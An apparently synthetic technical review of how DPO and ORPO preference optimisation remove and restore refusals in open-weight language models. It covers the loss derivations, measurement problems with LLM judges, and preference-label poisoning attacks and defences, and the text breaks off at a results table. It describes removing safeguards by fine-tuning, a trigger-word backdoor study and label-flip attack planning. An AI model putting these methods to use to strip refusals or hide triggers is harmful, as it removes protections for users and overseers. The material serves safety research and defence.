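# Removing and restoring refusals with preference optimisation: how DPO and ORPO affect safety-aligned language models

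## Refusals, fine-tuning and how safety is measured

A safety-aligned language model is one that its developer trained, before release, to refuse harmful requests. One way to teach this is preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Two widely used versions are direct preference optimisation (DPO), which measures change against a frozen copy of the starting model, and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to ordinary training on example answers. Neither method is specific to harmful content, so developers use both to teach refusals, other people use them to remove refusals, and the same methods can restore refusals afterwards.

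Models learn to refuse late in their training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus that includes harmful material. Developers filter out some of that material, then train the model further on example answers and on preferences. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects descriptions of four open models that show how practice varies. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on a mix of helpful, safety and borderline examples, then applied DPO to adversarial and borderline prompts. Google DeepMind filtered the data for Gemma 2 and used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhipu AI gave GLM-4 tricky unsafe questions and had people label the harmful answers. Mistral AI says little about safety training for its 7-billion-parameter model, which depends more on the instructions an operator places before the conversation.

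Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that this late training leaves the model's representations of harmful content in place and only makes them lead to a refusal instead of an answer. They found that in models that had lost their refusals through harmless fine-tuning, adding a fixed refusal-style prefix could halve the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. This result is consistent with their account but does not prove it.

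A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can screen requests, filter answers and cut off users. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that it can do none of this once it publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can continue training the model, which can change its refusals as readily as anything else it has learned.

### Training on answers and on pairs

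Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \mathcal{M}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The loss shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write exactly that answer. If the answer is a refusal, the model learns to refuse; if it complies, the model learns to comply. SFT has no way of marking an answer as bad.

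The labels in a preference pair determine whether training adds or removes refusals. For example, a prompt might ask how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The chosen answer is to blot the stain and soak the shirt in cold water, and the rejected answer is an apology and a refusal. Training on this pair makes the model more likely to help with laundry. If the two labels are swapped, the same procedure on the same text trains the model to decline laundry questions. With a dangerous request in place of the laundry question, the original labels would remove a refusal and the swapped labels would add one.

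To remove refusals, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 390 unsafe questions, each with a refusal and an unsafe answer, and marked the unsafe answer as chosen. To restore refusals, they marked the safe answer as chosen instead.

Preference labels can teach a model to refuse as well as to answer, but the supply of data for the two is uneven. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), an account of multilingual safety training, lists 91,642 SFT examples that pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, but only 1,758 DPO pairs for harmful prompts. After SFT the model never complied with most of those prompts, so there was no bad answer to use as the rejected response. Short harmless requests, which teach the model when to answer, yielded 14,909 pairs, over eight times as many.

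Most of the experiments on this subject train an adapter, a small set of new weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only those two, so a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers at rank 8 instead of about 16.8 million. QLoRA does the same on a model compressed to 4-bit precision, which saves memory. AdaLoRA gives a higher rank to the matrices that matter more and prunes the less useful parts. IA3 trains only short vectors that turn the model's internal signals up or down. Whoever trains a LoRA adapter can then merge it into the original weights, which leaves the next user no separate part to remove.

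Zhang and colleagues use "LoRA" to mean SFT through a LoRA adapter. This is confusing because they also used adapters to train with DPO and ORPO, which are losses. A ranking of LoRA against DPO therefore mainly compares training objectives, not training with and without an adapter.

### Removing refusals and restoring them

The first situation is removal, where someone has an open-weight model and wants it to answer harmful questions put in plain words, without specially crafted prompts (jailbreaks). The attacker that Zhang and colleagues describe does not know how the developer trained the refusals, and wants to keep the model's general abilities intact while using little data and computing power. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened refusals on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, published between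 January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. (These figures count repositories, not distinct sets of weights.) DPO is among the techniques in use, but a single automated tool that suppresses refusals without any fine-tuning accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. Experiments with preference optimisation therefore cover one of several ways to remove refusals.

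Developers can also remove refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues test separately for the case where a developer fine-tunes a model for an ordinary task, weakens its refusals without noticing and then publishes it.

The second situation is restoration, or realignment. A company receives a model from a third party it does not trust and wants to make the model refuse harmful requests before putting it into service. It does not know whether anyone altered the model or, if so, with which method or data. Companies often use the third party's model instead of the developer's original because it has a skill they want. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a case of this kind, in which an attacker simultaneously trains a model to write database queries and to comply with harmful requests. The defender does not know the attacker's prompt template,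 the fixed wording wrapped around each request in training. In one of the worse cases, applying an existing repair method to Llama-2-7B-Chat under the wrong template cut accuracy on the queries from 0.608 to 0.078, and the model still answered 66.9% of harmful prompts harmfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical protections for open-weight models in general as immature.

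### What the scores count

Five measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | Test prompts | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafety score | Harmful questions | Share that get an answer judged unsafe |
| Attack success rate | Harmful or adversarial prompts | Share that get a harmful answer |
| Refusal rate | Usually harmful prompts | Share that the model declines |
| Over-refusal, or false refusal rate | Harmless prompts | Share that the model declines |
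| Utility | General benchmarks unrelated to safety | Accuracy or a similar score |

The first two rest on the same arithmetic. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and a set $\mathcal{D}$ of test prompts,

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Judge}(x, \mathcal{M}_\theta(x)) = \text{unsafe}\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for an unsafe verdict and 0 otherwise. Papers on fine-tuning often call the result an attack success rate even when the prompts contain no trick, because the attack they have in mind is the fine-tuning itself.

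A model can fail to refuse and still produce only nonsense or a joke, so the refusal rate can't be found by subtracting the unsafety score from one. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect unsafety score of zero, so over-refusal needs its own test. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, shows how much results can differ between measures. After SFT followed by DPO, the model refused every harmful prompt and only 11% of the harmless ones, but 94–95% of its refusals were rated low in quality because DPO had rewarded the choice to refuse, not fluent Hausa.

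Studies also measure utility, because an altered model can score as harmful even if the attack has damaged its general ability. Zhang and colleagues average four benchmarks, covering exam questions, school mathematics, yes-or-no reading questions and everyday physical reasoning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes utility part of the definition of a successful attack, counting only altered models that lost at most 10% of their score on a general knowledge benchmark. Under that limit, at least one attack still succeeded on each of the 21 open-weight models tested, and every model's worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the limit, some models scored as more harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make their answers useful.

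Refusals can also distort measurements of ability, because a refusal looks like an inability to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this on multiple-choice tests by taking the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what it would go on to write.

### Language models as judges

Zhang and colleagues put 1,900 harmful questions to the models, which produces too many answers for people to read for every model and training method. Researchers usually use a judge instead, a second language model that is given the question, the answer and often a written safety policy. Some judges label the answer "safe" or "unsafe"; others give it a score, say from 1 to 5, and the researchers pick a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues took the majority vote of three judges, two of them built for safety classification. On a sample, agreement between the vote and human labels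 was 0.84.

The measured attack success rate depends a good deal on the choice of judge, and also on the cutoff score. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators on identical answers. For the same 520 answers from Llama 3 under one prompt attack, one evaluator gave a success rate of 1.9%, another gave 7.7%, and a human annotator gave 5.0%. The first evaluator made Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2, while the second made it look less safe. With a single judge scoring answers from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

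Large differences held up better across evaluators. Deleting the model's internal refusal signal outperformed the prompt attack by 58 to 91 points under all eight. A sixty-point gap between two training methods will probably remain if the evaluator changes, but a three-point gap may not.

Some of the errors LLM judges make directly affect how refusal training is measured. Refusal training adds apologies to a model's answers, and in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), apologetic wording alone shifted the preferences of the most sensitive judges by more than 10%. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), retelling harmful answers as stories raised the share of harmful answers that one judge missed by 0.24. Fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, and according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges checked on one model's answers lose accuracy on another's, at times to little better than chance. Giving every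 judge the same policy does not solve the problem either, since most of the 13 judges tested in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) kept applying their own definition of harm when told to use a different one.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing two rates. Both rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, with the same notion of success, the same kind of harmful goals and the same rules for the attacker. Each rate must also measure its quantity accurately. Their formal treatment covers only prompt attacks, but the conditions also apply to fine-tuning. A single study can rank training methods against each other if it uses one question set, one judge and one cutoff throughout. Researchers can seldom rank methods using numbers from two different studies. Huang, Hu and colleagues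 (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey with entries up to 2026, found papers using different names for the same property and measuring it by moderation model, by GPT-4 score or by a search for stock phrases. Even among altered versions of the same models, Hossain and colleagues found correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 between their main harmfulness test and three others.

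### Early findings and what followed

Between 4 October and 9 November 2023, five groups reported that a small amount of fine-tuning undoes refusals. The best-known of these papers is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Its harmfulness rate is the share of 330 test prompts whose answers got the top score of 5 from a GPT-4 judge. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%.

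Harmless data did less damage, though not none. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. (The starting figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because the operator's instructions did.)

Another of their experiments should worry anyone who receives an untrusted model. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three particular words came after the request. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary test prompts, close to that of an unmodified model, but rose to 63.3% when the words were added.

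Later work found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety more than it first seemed. Guo, Chen and colleagues report that attack success rates rose from near zero to as high as 85.7% after only 100 harmless examples, and that a few safety examples could restore the refusals. The models and their safety training differ from those behind the 16.1% reported in 2023, and 85.7% is the highest result across many conditions, not a typical one, so the two figures don't establish a steep decline in safety.

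In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe how companies that sell fine-tuning began to screen the data customers upload, and how attackers responded by disguising harmful examples or selecting the harmless ones that do the most damage. Screening is imperfect anyway. One moderation model they tested missed 7.71% of harmful examples and removed 3.64% of harmless ones. Defences now exist for every stage, from filtering the pretraining corpus to repairing a model after an attack.

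Most of the attacks and defences in the survey rely on SFT rather than preference optimisation, although one of the October 2023 papers, by Yi and colleagues, had already used DPO with reversed preferences to remove refusals. Huang and colleagues list defences that use preference pairs among the problems still under-explored.

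## What the DPO and ORPO losses reward

DPO and ORPO both train a model on preference pairs, but their losses reward different outcomes. The difference shows up on prompts where the model can do something other than refuse or comply, such as change the subject.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

DPO simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to score answers and then train the language model to write high-scoring ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss on preference pairs can replace both steps.

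Their derivation starts from an assumption about how people choose. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be the chosen and rejected answers. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ as

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

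The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is 2 higher wins 88% of the time.

The language model should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

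Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the frozen reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model writes. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

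The objective can be rearranged into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and its divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best model therefore multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer at 0.02 draws level with one at 0.90 once its reward is 0.38 higher. With $\beta=1$ it needs an advantage of 3.8.

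Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label gives the DPO loss:

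$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta), \qquad m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The margin $m_\theta$ is the logarithm of how many times larger the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is under the model being trained than under the reference model. If training starts from the reference model, every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

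Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

Each training step goes against the gradient, so it pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

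A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fall sooner. With $\beta=1$, it drops to 0.1 once the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown ninefold. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio must grow about 3.5 billion times, or by about a quarter per token over a hundred tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a larger $\beta$ instead strengthens the push when the model separates the two answers less well than the reference does.

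A larger margin always lowers the loss. In a dataset built to add refusals, the preferred response to a harmful prompt is always a refusal, and in one built to remove them it is always compliance, so the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite gap in reward. The parameter $\beta$ then controls how quickly the gradient weakens as the margin grows, but doesn't set a distance at which the model stops moving. Short training helps limit the drift, and developers usually run DPO for only a few passes through the data, according to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024).

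### The choice of reference model

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model has already gone through SFT, and the answers in the preference pairs are samples from it. When no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making one by first training on the chosen answers, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

Zhang and colleagues used the starting model as the reference, with the aim of preserving utility. The reference was therefore the safety-aligned model during removal and the already altered model during restoration. In both cases, on harmful prompts, DPO measures change from the behaviour that the training is meant to replace. The removal experiments also departed from the assumption that the pairs come from the reference model, because their unsafe answers came from ChatGPT.

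The reference model also constrains the trained model less than the derivation suggests. The KL penalty in the original objective covers every answer that the model might write, but the DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) states that DPO optimises the relative margin between the two answers and does not directly constrain their absolute probabilities or how the remaining probability is distributed.

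### The ORPO loss

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used SFT to train a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers in a set of dialogue pairs, and found that the rejected answers became more likely too. The model learned the general style of the dialogues, which both kinds of answer shared, and the SFT loss did not penalise the rejected ones. ORPO addresses this by adding such a penalty to SFT, so a developer needs neither a separate SFT stage nor a reference model.

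The penalty uses a length-normalised probability. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens,

$$P_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big),$$

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000014, but $P_\theta$ is 0.8. The odds of an answer, and the full loss, are

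$$\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y^+) \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the odds-ratio term, which falls as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. Length normalisation makes the odds differ from a plain probability. Without it, almost any long answer would have a probability near zero, $1-P$ would be close to 1, and the odds would be nearly the same as the probability.

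Hong and colleagues chose odds over probabilities because they wanted a mild penalty on rejected answers. Equal changes in probability move the log odds ratio further than the log probability ratio, so the model can satisfy the loss without lowering the rejected answer's probability as much. In their comparison, the average log probability of rejected answers quickly fell below −4 with the probability ratio, but reached that level with the odds ratio only after the model had begun to overfit.

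The gradient of the odds-ratio term, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is

$$-\frac{1}{1+\text{OR}}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y^+\mid x)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right],$$

where OR is the ratio of the chosen odds to the rejected odds. (The original paper leaves out the leading minus sign.) Hong and colleagues write that the denominators amplify the gradient when an answer's probability is low, but the formula has the opposite effect: $1/(1-P)$ is 1.02 at a probability of 0.02 and 10 at 0.90. The gradient of $\log P$ itself usually shrinks as $P$ nears 1, and the denominator offsets this, so a very likely refusal still gets a strong push downwards.

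ORPO's weight $1/(1+\text{OR})$ is close to 1 when the model strongly prefers the rejected answer and close to 0 when it strongly prefers the chosen one. DPO's weight starts at 0.5 in both cases because it depends on how much the model's preference has changed from the reference model's. When someone trains a model to refuse a harmful prompt it already refuses, ORPO's odds-ratio term contributes almost nothing, while DPO still trains the model to prefer the refusal more strongly.

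Zhang and colleagues' appendix gives ORPO's odds-ratio term as $-\log\sigma(\text{OR})$, omitting the logarithm inside $\sigma$. The original has $-\log\sigma(\log\text{OR})$, as does *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference losses. Without the inner logarithm, the term could never exceed 0.693 and would barely change the model when it strongly prefers the rejected answer, as it usually does at the start of refusal removal. Zhang and colleagues trained with an existing software library, so the omission is probably an error in the write-up rather than a different method.

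ORPO does not need a reference model. In a family of losses that Alfano and colleagues built to include both methods, ORPO corresponds to using a reference that gives every answer the same probability, which cancels out of the comparison, and adding an SFT term. The SFT term keeps the model near the training answers, but nothing in the ORPO loss measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. ORPO also takes less compute, since DPO has to run the reference model on both answers as well, which doubles the number of forward passes.

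### One harmful prompt, three possible answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a harmful prompt, each a single token: refusal with probability 0.90, compliance with 0.02 and evasion with 0.08. To remove the refusal, we make compliance the chosen answer and refusal the rejected one. The starting model is the reference, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

Now suppose that refusal falls to 0.09 while compliance stays at 0.02, so that evasion rises to 0.89. The ratio of compliance to refusal grows tenfold, the margin is $\log 10\approx 2.30$, and the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(0.230)\approx 0.585$, even though the model is no more likely to comply. The DPO loss would be the same if evasion stayed at 0.08 while refusal fell to 0.753 and compliance rose to 0.167.

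| State of the model | Refusal | Compliance | Evasion | DPO loss | ORPO, SFT term | ORPO, odds-ratio term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.693 | 3.91 | 6.09 |
| More evasion | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.585 | 3.91 | 1.77 |
| More compliance | 0.753 | 0.167 | 0.08 | 0.585 | 1.79 | 2.78 |

ORPO's loss differs between more evasion and more compliance. Its SFT term starts at $-\log 0.02\approx 3.91$ and falls only when compliance becomes more likely. The odds-ratio term falls further when probability moves to evasion than when it moves to compliance, so which outcome has the lower total loss depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$, the total is 4.52 at the start, 4.09 with more evasion and 2.07 with more compliance. The evasive model would have the lower loss only if $\lambda$ were above about 2.1, and the largest value that Hong and colleagues tried was 1.0.

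The DPO loss does not constrain the reward of evasion, because each pair compares only compliance with refusal and any value for that reward fits the label equally well. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme case in which the chosen answer has a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0 and a third answer 0.8. The DPO loss is zero there, whereas an SFT loss reaches zero only when the chosen answer has a probability of 1.

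These numbers show what each loss permits, not the path that training takes. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If training could adjust the three logits freely, the DPO gradient would raise the logit for compliance, lower the one for refusal by the same amount and leave the one for evasion alone. When the loss reached 0.585, the probabilities would be 0.665 for refusal, 0.148 for compliance and 0.187 for evasion. The probability of compliance, the chosen answer, would rise along this path and approach 1 with further training.

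In this example, ORPO with $\lambda=0.1$ takes its first step in almost the same direction as DPO. Under plain gradient descent that step would be about 22 times as large, although commonly used optimisers largely even out such differences in scale. The toy model therefore shows only that the DPO loss would not correct evasion if something else in the network produced it. It gives no reason to expect that DPO will produce evasion.

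A developer can also add an SFT term to DPO. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on general instruction-following with weights from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 worked best. Even that small weight would break the tie in the table, giving 0.70 for more evasion and 0.64 for more compliance. Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO with an SFT term, which would have helped separate the effect of ORPO's SFT term from the effect of its lack of a reference model.

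### The same example in reverse

In restoration, a model whose refusals have been removed might comply with probability 0.90, refuse with probability 0.02 and evade with probability 0.08. This model is the reference, and refusal is now the chosen answer. If the probability of compliance falls to 0.09 and that of refusal stays at 0.02, the DPO loss again falls from 0.693 to 0.585, while ORPO's SFT term again stays at 3.91.

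The arithmetic is the same for removing and restoring refusals, but the goals differ. Someone removing refusals needs the model to comply, so evasion (here, any answer that neither refuses nor complies, including nonsense) is a failure, whereas someone restoring them mainly needs the model to stop giving harmful answers. An unsafety score would count most evasions as safe, so in this example it would fall from 0.90 to 0.09 even though the model had not learned to refuse. The freedom that DPO leaves is therefore a drawback in removal and may be harmless in restoration, at least by that measure. However, a company might not want to deploy a model that answers harmful prompts with nonsense.

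### Reversing a label

Removal and restoration can use the same pairs with the labels exchanged. In DPO, reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, and the two losses differ by exactly the scaled margin:

$$-\log\sigma(-\beta m_\theta) - \big(-\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)\big) = \beta m_\theta.$$

In the evasive state above, reversing the label raises the loss from 0.585 to 0.815, a difference of 0.230. At the start of training, the two labels give gradients of equal size in opposite directions. As the model learns one label, the gradient from that label shrinks and the gradient from a reversed one grows. If a mostly correct dataset contains a few wrong labels, those labels therefore give the largest gradients once the model has learned the others.

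The identity is especially useful for log-linear models, in which each answer has a fixed feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ and a probability proportional to $\exp(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta)$. The gradient of the margin is then the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, $v=\psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-)$, so reversing a label shifts the gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the current weights are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) used this result to plan attacks. Because each reversal adds a known, fixed vector, an attacker can look for a set of labels whose vectors add up to the gradient change they want. ORPO has no such constant shift, because its odds depend on the current probabilities and because reversing a label also changes the answer that its SFT term trains on.

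Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, used the same property to defend against reversed labels. The length of $\beta v$ measures how much damage reversing that pair could do, and it is the same whichever response is labelled as preferred. A defender can therefore compute it before training without knowing which labels are wrong. One of their methods, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs whose reversal could do the most damage, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither method tries to detect the reversed labels. For log-linear models, and under further assumptions about the training, they proved limits on how far any set of up to $K$ reversals can move the result.

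Their main experiment used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, with fixed features from a small text-embedding model, and reversed 30% of the labels. They measured each trained model's KL divergence from a DPO model trained on the correct labels, over 100 candidate answers per prompt. A lower divergence is better. "Regularised" means that the method also penalised distance from the reference weights.

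| Method | Random reversals | Pairs with the largest possible effect | Reversals chosen to reach a target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker reversed exactly the pairs that it deletes. Against the targeted attack it did worse than doing nothing, because it deleted only 42% of the reversed labels, along with many correct ones. Most of the improvement in that column came from regularisation, and trimming added a further 9%. An older method built for random errors had the best score on random reversals, 0.010, and the worst on the targeted attack, 1.079. In smaller tests on three datasets, the regularised methods beat plain DPO when an attacker had reversed 20% or 30% of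 the labels, but did worse at 5%.

None of these experiments tested refusals. Yang and colleagues measured distance from a correctly trained model, which they note is not a direct measure of answer quality. A model could be close to the correct one on average and still differ on the few prompts where refusing matters. The defence is irrelevant to someone who removes refusals from downloaded weights, since that person chooses all the labels. It could help a developer who trains on preference data from outside, but Trim-K might delete a disproportionate number of the pairs that teach the model to refuse. A refusal and a compliant answer tend to look very different, so their feature vectors may be far apart.

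### From the formulas to a large network

Some of these results also hold for a large network. Two models that give the same probabilities to the answers in a pair have the same loss on it, whatever their architecture. The identity for reversed labels holds for any model that can be trained by gradient descent. The shift in the gradient, however, is no longer fixed and depends on the current weights. Yang and colleagues also tried their methods on a non-linear model with only eight hidden units, where regularised Trim-K again beat regularised DPO. Their guarantees do not cover that model.

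The formulas do not determine where probability goes during training. In the three-answer example each logit could move on its own, but in a real network the same weights produce every answer, so a step that makes one answer less likely can drag others down with it. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives the exact condition for a small DPO step. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ as in the DPO gradient above, the step changes the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in proportion to

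$$\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+,g^-\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \langle g^+,g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2.$$

The chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the inner product of their gradients, $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$, is smaller than the squared length of each gradient. In the example with free logits it is −0.10, so the condition holds. When two answers share much of their wording, the inner product can be large and positive. The chosen answer may then become less likely even as the loss falls, which is called likelihood displacement.

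ORPO's SFT term counteracts this but does not always prevent it. When Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M on dialogue data with $\lambda=1.0$, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. When they trained the larger Mistral 7B on a different dataset with the same $\lambda$, both kinds of answer became less likely. With $\lambda=0.1$, Mistral's chosen answers became more likely, and its rejected answers did not become less likely. The loss had the same form in all three runs, so these results could not have been predicted from its form alone.

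Zhang and colleagues tested their models on harmful questions that were not in the training data. Neither loss has a term for how far a change spreads from the training questions to new ones, which depends on what the network has already learned. Zhang and colleagues also kept the software's default settings, so they compared the two losses only at particular strengths. A different $\beta$ or $\lambda$ could change the size of the gap between them.

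## Removing refusals: six methods tested on four models

Zhang and colleagues compared DPO, ORPO and four forms of SFT as ways of removing refusals. They released the study in April 2026, and it appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026 in July. They concluded that ORPO works best, and it did get the highest average unsafety score of the six methods, 0.754, compared with 0.416 for DPO. But ORPO's lead over ordinary LoRA training comes entirely from one model, Gemma 2, and the SFT methods used different settings from the two preference methods.

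### Models, training data and judges

The four models were the developers' own chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GLM-4-9B and Gemma-2-9B. Zhang and colleagues applied each of the six methods to a fresh copy of each model. LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3 all used the SFT loss, while DPO and ORPO trained LoRA adapters with their own losses. An appendix adds a seventh method, full-parameter SFT, which changes every weight in the model.

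All the methods used the same 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 kinds of harm, and the same unsafe answers. Only DPO and ORPO also trained on the refusals.

The 1,900 test questions came from four public collections. Zhang and colleagues first removed any that closely resembled a training question. The test questions covered ten of the 13 kinds of harm in the training data.

The three judges were Meta's Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The main text describes a majority vote, but according to the appendix, an answer counted as unsafe only if "more than two" of the three judges called it unsafe, which taken literally means all of them. Requiring unanimity would lower every unsafety score, but it probably wouldn't change the order of methods with widely different scores.

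To check the judges, Zhang and colleagues labelled 200 answers by hand, half from an original model and half from an altered one. Agreement was 0.84, so the judges and the human labels differed on about 32 answers. The researchers did not report whether the judges more often missed unsafe answers or flagged safe ones, or whether the judges were equally accurate for every training method. Errors of this size matter little when two methods differ by 0.5, but they could easily produce a difference of 0.02.

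### Unsafety scores

The last column of the table leaves out Gemma 2.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | GLM-4 | Gemma 2 | Average | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.351 | 0.531 | 0.248 | 0.022 | 0.288 | 0.377 |
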